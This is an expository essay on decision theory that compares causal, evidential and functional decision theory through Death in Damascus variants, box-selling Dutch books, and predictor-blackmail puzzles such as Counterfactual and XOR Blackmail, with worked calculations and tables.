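Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to press. *Egan and Agents*, which defends a modified EDT, reports that in informal polls, philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed with him. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about it. Deliberational CDT gets close to Egan's verdict, because with these numbers Johnny's deliberation settles when he is about 10 per cent confident that he will press. But if he then acts in proportion to his credences, he will occasionally press. Another defence of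 CDT, *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if we take an agent's options to be intentions.

An act is *ratifiable* if it would still have the highest causal expected utility once you were certain that you would choose it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring EDT's verdicts closer to those of causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable act. Neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable for Johnny, and neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. According to Khan, this is why Gibbard and Harper considered instability the right answer in Death in Damascus. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts permits nothing in either of these last two problems, unless it also counts mixtures of acts.

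### Paying to be unpredictable

If Death's power comes from predicting you, you might pay to become less predictable. The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to CDT in 2014. In Soares and Levinstein's version, fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers you a coin for $1. If you buy it, the coin toss determines which city you go to. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin, but not how it will land.

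Buying the coin gives you a 50 per cent chance of survival, and not buying it means certain death, yet a causal reasoner doesn't buy it. Wherever Death is, the coin sends you to the other city half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. Staying is worth 1,000 times the probability that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth 1,000 times the probability that he is in Damascus. Those two values add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more, which is always better than the coin. EDT also values the coin at 499, but it values staying and fleeing at 0.

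In *On Dicing with Death*, a dissertation defending CDT, Lu asks why anyone would pay for a coin toss when she could randomise for free, for example by tossing the dollar she would have paid. William Harper argued in 1986 that someone who deliberates her way to the balance point in effect becomes a chance device. He assumed that Death could not predict what such an agent would do, whereas Ahmed assumes that Death can. The causal theorist Wolfgang Schwarz works out how much depends on this assumption in *Dicing with death*, his reply to Ahmed's paper of the same title. Here survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the coin costs a small fee *d*. The "tie-break" is whatever finally moves an undecided agent towards one city.

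| What Death can foresee | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, and EDT does better only in the third, which is Ahmed's case. Lu doubts that the third row is coherent, because if you can't tell where your own deliberation will end, it is unclear how Death could. He might extrapolate from your past behaviour, but you have never met him before. He might simulate your reasoning, but in Lu's view that would take him only as far as the balance point. This last step is weak. The tie-break seems random to you because you can't see its causes, but a simulation detailed enough to include them would reproduce it.

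Lu also tries to explain why people want the coin. Suppose a goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of penalties by reading the kicker's tiny movements, and you have a gadget that randomises your shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar on your hand. You should obviously use it. Now suppose the goalkeeper picks a side as you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now scar you without improving your chances, and that people who buy Ahmed's coin are confusing these two situations. But if the second goalkeeper really does save 99 per cent of ordinary shots, players who use the gadget will score about half the time and everyone else almost never, so it is easier to doubt his record than to accept it and refuse the gadget.

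Schwarz accepts the third row for the sake of argument but denies that CDT recommends indecision in that case. If you are undecided and Death can foresee what you will end up doing, you are certain to die, so going to either city or tossing the coin looks better than staying undecided. Tossing the coin isn't stable either. If you are sure you will toss it, you think Death is equally likely to be in each city, so walking straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without the fee. No act or state of indecision is stable, which Schwarz calls "a little awkward".

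He tries to soften this by making the coin toss more harmful. Suppose that you lose both arms if you toss the coin. EDT may still recommend tossing it, but if you are confident that you will toss, going directly to Aleppo seems to give you the same chance of avoiding Death with your arms intact. This is a fair description of how things look to someone about to toss, but anyone who acts on it will have gone to Aleppo by choice, and Death will have foreseen that.

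Schwarz also suggests that when no state is stable, we might still rank the unstable ones by their expected utility. Deciding to toss the coin then comes out best, so a causal theorist who adopted this ranking as an extra rule would agree with Ahmed. Elsewhere, Schwarz says he wants decision theory to serve as an instruction for building an ideal agent, and to give an answer even when no option is ratifiable. He imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but that Death's sister will strike you down if you finish deliberating unsure what you will do. It seems clear that you should pick a city, though neither choice is ratifiable. He isn't sure what the general rule should be.

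### Climbing Olympus

Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that CDT might handle the coin case with a more sophisticated account of deliberation. They designed *Death on Olympus* to rule out that defense. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, as before, but if you die on Olympus you get to talk to the gods, which you value at $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

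| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column. Since you can't affect where Death goes, every standard version of CDT rules out climbing, and further deliberation doesn't change that. A causal reasoner goes to one of the cities and gets 0, while someone who climbs meets Death at the top and gets 500. EDT therefore recommends climbing, as does the theory Soares and Levinstein propose.

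EDT can recommend climbing even if Death is sometimes wrong. If he is right with probability *r*, climbing is worth 500*r* − (1 − *r*) under EDT and going to either city is worth 1,000(1 − *r*), so EDT recommends climbing whenever *r* is above about two-thirds.

Soares and Levinstein turn to unstable problems because they expect people to agree about them more than about Newcomb's problem. Olympus doesn't serve that purpose well, because the people who do best there choose a causally dominated act, just as one-boxers do. A two-boxer can again reply that the climber was lucky in her circumstances and then chose badly, since with Death waiting on Olympus she could have gone to Aleppo and lived. Anyone who accepts that reply in Newcomb's problem has little reason to give it up here. The random coin is a harder case for the two-boxer. CDT has no dominance argument against buying the coin, because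 buying it is better if Death is in the city you would otherwise have gone to.

### Selling boxes to causal reasoners

Causal theorists can say that in all the cases so far, the agent was in a bad position before she chose anything. The predictor had already left a box empty for the two-boxer, and Death already had an appointment with his victim. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which the agent could decline to play and lose nothing, but pays to play anyway.

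A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right, and the buyer can't randomise in a way she can't foresee.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would take the first or the second box, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would take neither. The first box holds money unless she predicted that he would take it, so its probability of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For the second box it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

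(*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀ ≥ 1

and at least one of the boxes must be at least 50 per cent likely to be full. CDT values buying that box at no less than 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer buys. But the box that he actually chooses is full only 25 per cent of the time, and on average he makes 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He will agree with this figure as soon as he has paid. EDT uses it from the start and recommends buying nothing.

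The causal theorist can reply that the person who walks away has turned down a chance to buy $3 for $1, because both boxes hold $3 if the seller predicted him correctly. But he keeps all his money, while causal reasoners lose money on average.

Being hard to predict would protect a causal reasoner from the loss only if he were completely unpredictable. A seller who is right 55 per cent of the time can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are somewhat predictable even when it costs them. One rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents by October 2020, and had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A deterministic program whose code the seller can read is completely predictable, so if following CDT required unpredictability,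 no such program could follow it, which would be a strange conclusion.

A buyer with a truly random coin could toss it to choose between the boxes and would gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires him to toss, since tossing is never better than choosing the better of the two boxes. The seller can also deter tossing by watching for it and emptying both boxes when she sees it. Tossing then *causes* the buyer to lose about a dollar, so he goes back to choosing a box directly.

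Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help, because no option looks best once the buyer is sure he will choose it. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure he will buy neither, both look worth buying.

A more promising repair drops the assumption that he has a single probability for each box. He might instead consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. Neither box then seems worth $1. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every distribution. This version of CDT keeps the dominance principle but gives up the rule CDT was meant to refine, which is to maximise expected utility with one set of probabilities.

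### Losing money for certain

So far the buyer loses only on average, and part of the disagreement between EDT and CDT is about what an agent should expect. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

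On Monday, the buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if she offers them. He predicts the outcome of that purchase as he would for any other buyer, and expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid the offer. This guarantees him a loss of $0.20, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem. It recommends committing to one box before the predictor examines you, and taking both boxes afterwards. Causal theorists can explain this change, because the examination ends your influence over the contents of the box. That explanation doesn't apply to the buyer, who learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. The only change is that on Tuesday he makes the choice he was predicting on Monday.

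Schwarz defends this asymmetry in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which responds to Ahmed's similar puzzle, Newcomb Insurance. In this puzzle, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor, who is almost always right, expected you to take only that box. After choosing, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

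| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | 175 | −25 |

When the time comes to bet, you should obviously bet that she was right. But both plans that include this bet are dominated. In both columns, the first row is worse than the fourth and the third is worse than the second. Ahmed argues that if it is wrong to choose an act when you know that another would have left you better off, it must also be wrong to choose a sequence of acts when you know that another sequence would have left you better off, and that CDT makes this second kind of choice.

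Schwarz rejects the second principle, arguing that you control only what you do now and should treat your future acts like another person's. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, you can't choose the fourth row while standing in front of the boxes, because you know you will later bet on the predictor being right.

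This is a good answer to Newcomb Insurance, where people who follow the dominated plan in the first row nearly always leave with $125. It also justifies the buyer's payment on Monday, given what he will do on Tuesday. But it doesn't justify Tuesday's purchase, which causes the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that even someone who used EDT on Monday would pay the 20 cents if he knew he would use CDT on Tuesday.

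### Can you predict what you are about to do?

Causal theorists also point out that EDT loses money in some problems. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes one with a series of choices, and argues that for almost any two theories, one predictably does better than the other in some case.

In an example from Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet pays more, and if she hears that she will lose, it loses less. Under EDT she therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and she loses 70 cents a game on average. A causal reasoner ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

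In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the causal reasoner has no credences about which bet she will take. If she were sure that she would bet on the Yankees and then heard that she would lose, she could infer that the Red Sox were going to win, and she would want to switch. Her decision would be as unstable as the one in Damascus. CDT's clear advantage over EDT in this example therefore depends on her having no credences about her own choice, but deliberational CDT requires her to start with some.

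Some philosophers think that she shouldn't have such an opinion. Isaac Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, so that while you are deciding between two acts, you can't coherently assign probabilities to your doing them. One argument for this assumes that credences guide bets. If someone offers you a bet that you will do something, you can win by doing it, so the odds you accept reveal what you plan to do rather than how confident you are. Joyce disagrees with Levi, and Alan Hájek argued in 2016 that deliberation requires these probabilities. Yang Liu and Huw Price consider the dispute largely verbal. Lu, who surveys this debate, sides with Hájek, but adds that an agent without such credences can still reason, "Suppose I stay. Then Death is almost certainly here, and I should flee." That is enough to show that CDT doesn't endorse staying.

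Levi's view would stop the deliberational calculation before it began, but it would also leave a causal reasoner without probabilities he needs. When Death is never wrong, your probability that he is in Damascus is the same as your probability that you will stay. If you can't assign a probability to staying, you can't assign one to Death's location either, and CDT has nothing to multiply the payoffs by. CDT can still recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem and rule out the climb up Olympus, because dominance requires no probabilities. In Damascus neither act dominates, so CDT recommends nothing. In the two-box sale, a buyer with no probabilities for the seller's prediction can't make the calculation that leads him to buy a box on Tuesday, but CDT can't recommend that he keep his dollar either.

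## Why does a causal reasoner pay a blackmailer who can predict it?

The seller of boxes made money from causal reasoners by offering them something they wanted to buy. A blackmailer offers only not to harm her victims, so they would all prefer that she had left them alone. Whether she blackmails them at all may depend on how she expects them to respond.

### What makes a threat work

Economists were studying threats long before anyone wrote about blackmailers who read their victims' source code. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that some threats only inform the other side of what you would want to do anyway, such as fighting back against an attacker. Threats to do something that would hurt you too, such as ramming a car that won't give way, are more puzzling because once they fail, you have no reason to carry them out, and the other side knows this.

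Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats blackmail as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. The threatener can make an implausible threat more believable by binding himself irrevocably, by staking something he would lose if he didn't carry it out, by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or by seeming (or being) irrational. If the victim would lose 100 by complying and 150 by being punished, she should comply whenever she thinks resisting is more than two-thirds likely to bring punishment.

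Selten's 1976 model of kidnapping depends on a probability of this kind. As Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) explain in *Kidnapping model*, killing the hostage makes Selten's kidnapper worse off, so a rational kidnapper never does it, and a family sure he was rational would offer nothing. Selten therefore assumed that the kidnapper might kill irrationally, with probability *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *D* is his demand, *C* is the family's offer and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5 and the police have almost no chance of catching him, the largest demand the family will meet in full is a third of their loss if the hostage dies. The ransom approaches zero as *a* does.

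A threatener who can bind himself doesn't need to seem irrational. Schelling describes commitment as leaving the other party with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other sees this, the other has to yield. According to Kamiński (2017), Schelling's idea of a threat that isn't credible was hard to formalise until Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965. If the threatener is sure to carry out his threat, a target who reasons by backward induction will pay whenever the payment is smaller than the harm.

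### Counterfactual Blackmail

In a problem Soares and Fallenstein call *Counterfactual Blackmail*, the blackmailer has bound herself in this way. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets her predict its behaviour perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring her $100 million. She is honest, and cautious enough to release the virus only if she is quite sure the agent will pay. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars, with the researcher's first.

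```
Researcher
 ├─ does nothing ──────────────────────► 0, 0
 └─ releases the virus ──► Agent
                            ├─ pays ───► 100, −100
                            └─ refuses ► −150, −150
```

The tree has the same shape as the café game, with the researcher as the newcomer and the agent as the owner. If we work backwards, we find that the agent would pay, because it prefers losing 100 to losing 150. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. The agent's plan to refuse is like the owner's price war. It would keep the researcher away if she believed it, but the agent would not carry it out. In effect, each player threatens the other with a disaster for both, but only the researcher can make her threat credible, by releasing the virus.

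CDT, like backward induction, recommends paying. By the time the agent sees the demand, the researcher has already made her prediction and released the virus, and nothing the agent does can change either fact. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a causal reasoner pays. The researcher can work this out from the agent's source code, which is why she releases the virus. If the code had shown that the agent would refuse, she would not have released it, and the agent would have kept all its money without ever having to refuse. CDT therefore fails in the sense defined earlier, because it predictably leaves the agent $100 million poorer than a different way of choosing would have.

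EDT also recommends paying. Unlike the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, the virus is already in plain view. Refusing can't be evidence that there is no virus, and once the agent takes the virus as given, it expects to lose 100 if it pays and 150 if it refuses. (If the researcher never makes mistakes, a refusal after the virus appears has probability zero, and the second figure is undefined. A tiny chance of error is enough to define it.)

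Schelling had already noticed that stubborn people receive fewer threats. He thought genuine ignorance or obstinacy might be the best defence, since it would be more convincing than pretence. But he added that people should show obstinacy before the other side commits itself, because afterwards it only ensures that both sides lose. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher learns how the agent would respond to the virus before she releases it, so an agent that waits for a threat before deciding how to respond has already shown her whether it is obstinate.

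CDT would recommend that the agent bind itself to refuse if it could do so before the researcher got its code. It would not recommend this in Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein's harder variant, because there the researcher already has the code.

### How good does the blackmailer have to be?

If the researcher predicts perfectly, a refuser never receives the demand and so loses nothing. Suppose instead that she is right with probability *r* about both payers and refusers, and releases the virus whenever she predicts payment. A payer then receives the demand with probability *r* and loses 100*r* on average. A refuser receives it only when the researcher is wrong, and loses 150(1 − *r*) on average.

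| Researcher's accuracy | Payer's average loss ($ million) | Refuser's average loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 15 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

Refusing is the better policy when *r* is above 0.6. In general, if the demand is *d* and the harm is *h*, refusing is better when *rd* > (1 − *r*)*h*, which simplifies to

*r* > *h* / (*d* + *h*)

The smaller the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer must be before refusing is the better policy. If the researcher asked for only $1 million, she would have to be right more than 99.3 per cent of the time. A mediocre predictor can therefore still profit by asking for little, even from victims who choose the best policy.

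The researcher also takes a risk, because she gains $100 million if the agent pays but loses $150 million if it refuses. Releasing the virus is therefore worthwhile only if she is more than 60 per cent sure of payment. How sure she can be depends on how common payers are. Suppose her predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, but only 10 agents in every 100 would pay. She would correctly identify 9 of the payers and mistake 9 of the 90 refusers for payers. If she threatened all 18, she would gain $900 million from the payers and lose $1,350 million on the refusers. She would do better to threaten nobody, so the few payers are safe because refusers are so common.

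Some blackmailers may not predict at all. Let *u* be the probability that the blackmailer threatens whoever she meets, and suppose that otherwise she predicts with 90 per cent accuracy. A payer then receives the demand with probability 0.9 + 0.1*u*, and a refuser with probability 0.1 + 0.9*u*. Refusing is better when

150 × (0.1 + 0.9*u*) < 100 × (0.9 + 0.1*u*)

which holds when *u* is below 0.6. Even against perfect predictors, refusing stops being the better policy once more than two-thirds of blackmailers threaten indiscriminately. What protects a refuser is the difference between how often blackmailers threaten her and how often they threaten payers. If that difference is small, she mostly just suffers the harm.

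An agent that could tell the blackmailers apart would pay the indiscriminate ones and refuse the predictors. Predictors would then have a reason to pretend to be indiscriminate, or to commit to threatening everyone.

### When the letter arrives by mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Mechanical Blackmail* is a similar case with a much smaller demand. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that automatically sends the victim a letter, then publishes the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

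Once the letter has arrived, both CDT and EDT recommend paying $1,000 rather than losing $1,000,000. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever it runs, including in the blackmailer's model of her. She compares paying when she sees a letter, in which case she almost certainly receives one and loses $1,000, with refusing, in which case she almost certainly never receives one. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after the letter has come, because she still uses the same comparison.

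If the blackmailer is infallible, this advice is never tested, because refusers never get a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suppose that the blackmailer always recognises payers but mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. FDT still recommends refusing, even to an agent who has the letter and knows that the blackmailer mistook her for a payer.

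Among 10,000 refusers, 9 would receive letters and lose $9 million between them. If all 10,000 were payers, they would lose $10 million. Refusing saves an average of $100 per person, but each of the 9 loses $1,000,000 when she could have lost $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for utility, so the figures already account for any preference for paying a little over risking ruin.

FDT recommends refusing when the error rate is below 0.1 per cent and paying when it is above. At 0.1 per cent the two policies are equally good. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the agent pays, but this must be a slip for 0.11 per cent, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average.) A tiny change in the error rate can therefore reverse FDT's recommendation to someone who has already received a letter, even though the change doesn't affect what would happen if they paid or if they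 refused.

### Useful to be, irrational to do

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, thinks its advice about blackmail is "insane". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he gives an example in which Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmailing him. If she blackmails him and he exposes her, both suffer, because his secret comes out and she is revealed as a blackmailer. Donald would rather pay, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If he were known to be irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone.

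Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off as that kind of person, but not that it would be rational for him to refuse once Stormy has made her demand. He imagines a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay her $1. She is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and you are rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Blackmailers may usually leave refusers alone, but this one has already blackmailed you, and nothing you choose now can change that.

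A reader named James replied that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. For instance, if ruin would cost you $100,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer is right more than 99.999% of the time. Schwarz accepts this, but points out that FDT still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough. The reply therefore doesn't defeat his example, although the example may appeal partly because such a reliable blackmailer is hard to believe in.

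Schwarz also disputes the claim that refusers do better. Suppose 100 payers and 100 refusers face the researcher from Counterfactual Blackmail, and her predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. She threatens 90 of the payers and 10 of the refusers. Among the agents she threatens, payers lose $100 million each and refusers $150 million. Counting the agents she doesn't threaten as well, payers lose an average of $90 million and refusers $15 million. Schwarz thinks comparing only the threatened agents is closer to the right test of a decision theory, because it asks how well people handle a problem regardless of how they came to face it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare all the agents, because an agent's way of choosing affects which problems it faces. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

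Schwarz's position is consistent but has an uncomfortable consequence. A good predictor will still blackmail you if you intend to refuse but would pay once the letter arrived. To benefit from being a refuser, Donald must be someone who would actually refuse, and so, on Schwarz's view, someone who would act irrationally if Stormy misjudged him and sent the letter.

Schwarz suggests avoiding this by changing what Donald wants. If he is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, refusing maximises his utility, and CDT recommends it. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent would need to dislike giving in by more than the equivalent of $50 million, the difference between the two losses. A researcher who saw this in its code would not blackmail it, just as she would not blackmail an agent that followed FDT.

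James objects that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. The two remedies also lead to different behaviour when a blackmailer threatens everyone indiscriminately. The proud agent still refuses and loses an extra $50 million each time, while an agent that followed FDT and recognised such a blackmailer would pay.

### Doesn't reputation explain this already?

People often refuse blackmail because paying would invite more of it. This reason is consistent with CDT, since the deterrence is an effect of refusing. Refusing the researcher costs the agent $50 million more than paying now, but deterring one later demand saves it $100 million. A causal reasoner should therefore refuse if doing so has more than an even chance of deterring at least one further demand.

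Threateners have reputations too. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has future accidents to consider. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible, but that making threats at all can discourage others from cooperating.

Reputation explains refusal only when other people will find out about it and there are later encounters for it to affect. Schelling points out that you can't stake your reputation if the offer or the outcome stays secret. Schwarz stipulates that you will never face another blackmailer, so that your refusal has no value as a signal. Even then, FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer predicts your response reliably enough, whereas CDT recommends paying.

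Repetition doesn't always help a causal reasoner, either. Suppose the agent will meet exactly twenty researchers, one after another, who can't read its code but can see how it treated the earlier ones. It will pay the last researcher because there is nobody left to deter. She knows this, so refusing the nineteenth wouldn't deter her, and the agent will pay the nineteenth too. The same reasoning extends back to the first round, as in the Centipede game, so the agent pays all twenty.

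This is Selten's chain-store game, in which a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors. In the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), a competitor gets 0 if she stays out, *b* if she enters and the monopolist gives way, and *b* − 1 if she enters and the monopolist fights. Dividing the researcher's payoffs by 250 gives 0, 0.4 and −0.6, so *b* is 0.4. The monopolist's payoffs also match the agent's after similar rescaling.

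Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about the monopolist is enough to restore the value of a reputation. Suppose its competitors think it might enjoy fighting. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to fight early on, because giving way once would reveal that it doesn't. With *n* encounters left, a competitor stays out if she thinks the chance that it enjoys fighting is greater than *b* to the power *n*. In the blackmail version, suppose the researchers initially think there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is vengeful. Since 0.4³ is 6.4 per cent and 0.4⁴ is about 2.6 per cent, they hold back as long as at least four encounters remain. The first seventeen of the twenty researchers therefore make no demand, even if the agent is an ordinary causal reasoner.

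The agent is safe from those seventeen only because they can't tell what kind of agent it is. Researchers who had read its source code would know that it wasn't vengeful and would pay in the last encounter. The backward reasoning from the twentieth demand would then apply again, and all twenty researchers would threaten it.

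## Why does an evidential reasoner pay for good news it cannot bring about?

Once the virus is in place, an agent following either EDT or CDT would pay. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a demand, made without any threat, that only an evidential reasoner would meet.

In *Evidential Blackmail*, an artificial agent that trades on the stock market hears rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would force the executive out and cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains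 this procedure and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

There are four combinations of scandal and message, and the agent's policy determines which two of them can occur:

| | Possible if the agent would pay? | Possible if the agent would refuse? | Agent's loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal, message | No | Yes | 150 |
| Scandal, no message | Yes | No | 150 |
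| No scandal, message | Yes | No | 100 |
| No scandal, no message | No | Yes | 0 |

Suppose the message has arrived. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT uses the same probability of a scandal, *s*, for both acts, because nothing the agent does now can affect whether there is one:

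Pay: expected loss of 150*s* + 100

Refuse: expected loss of 150*s*

Refusing is better by $100 million whatever *s* is. A causal reasoner who knows she will refuse can infer from the message that the scandal is real, so the researcher has given her a free warning.

Before any message arrives, the two policies have very different expected costs, in millions of dollars:

Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

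Refuse: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

The scandal is equally likely under either policy, but the payer almost always hands over $100 million as well. For this reason, an evidential reasoner that could choose its policy in advance would choose to refuse. It would even pay up to $99.6 million for a filter that blocked the researcher's messages. But if it has done neither, it pays when a message comes.

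### The termite letter

The better-known version is Soares and Levinstein's *XOR Blackmail*, named after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to tell her that either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay.

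EDT recommends paying, because losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000, while CDT recommends refusing. If the probability of termites is *t*, a policy of paying costs 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) dollars on average, and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000*t*. Refusing is therefore cheaper unless termites are certain.

Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't what people normally understand by blackmail. The sender didn't put the termites in the house, and he won't remove them if the homeowner pays. All she gets for her money is evidence about her house. In Counterfactual Blackmail, by contrast, paying does prevent the harm, which is why CDT recommends it.

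Some people still feel that the homeowner should pay. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) records an exchange between Soares and an unnamed correspondent who felt this way. The correspondent agreed that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but thought that paying is best once the letter has come, since a homeowner who then pays must have no termites. Soares replied that she has no control over the termites. She controls only whether the letter comes when she has termites or when she doesn't, and paying means spending $1,000 to have it come when she doesn't. He was comparing policies without taking the letter's arrival into account, as functional decision theory does, which also recommends refusing. An evidential theorist thinks the homeowner should use all her evidence, including the letter.

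Soares adds that the problem still works if the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, and probably even at 51 per cent if termites cost enough compared with the payment. How accurate he must be also depends on how likely the harm is. If he is right with probability *r*, whatever the homeowner would do and whether or not she has termites, then the probability of termites given that she receives the letter and refuses is

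*tr* / (*tr* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*))

If termites are as unlikely as the scandal, at 0.4 per cent, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of termites if she refuses is about 28 per cent. Under EDT, refusing then has an expected cost of about $284,000, so she still pays the $1,000. But the agent in Evidential Blackmail would refuse an equally accurate researcher, since a 28 per cent chance of losing $150 million is better than a certain loss of $100 million. That agent would pay only if the researcher were right more than about 99.8 per cent of the time. Evidential reasoners are therefore much more vulnerable to small demands than to large ones.

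### Managing the news

In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent chooses an act because of what it would learn from performing it, even about matters it can't influence. Lewis compared this to an ostrich hiding its head in the sand. He had Newcomb's problem in mind and acknowledged that many philosophers who understand the issues disagree with him about it.

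Causal theorists can consider some of what an act reveals. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow, 2020) distinguishes news that the world is good in ways you can't control from news about whether the act itself would make things better or worse. Fleeing Damascus is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, and therefore that fleeing will kill you. Paying for the termite letter is evidence that the house is sound, but not that paying does any good.

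For a long time, the standard example of managing the news was the *smoking lesion*. Suppose that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and that smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. The lesion plays the same part as the student's hidden talent, so under CDT someone who enjoys smoking can carry on, while EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. *Egan and Agents* quotes a gentler version from Huw Price, in which the condition that leads to a migraine also makes people eat chocolate. Most people would say that a chocolate lover should eat it.

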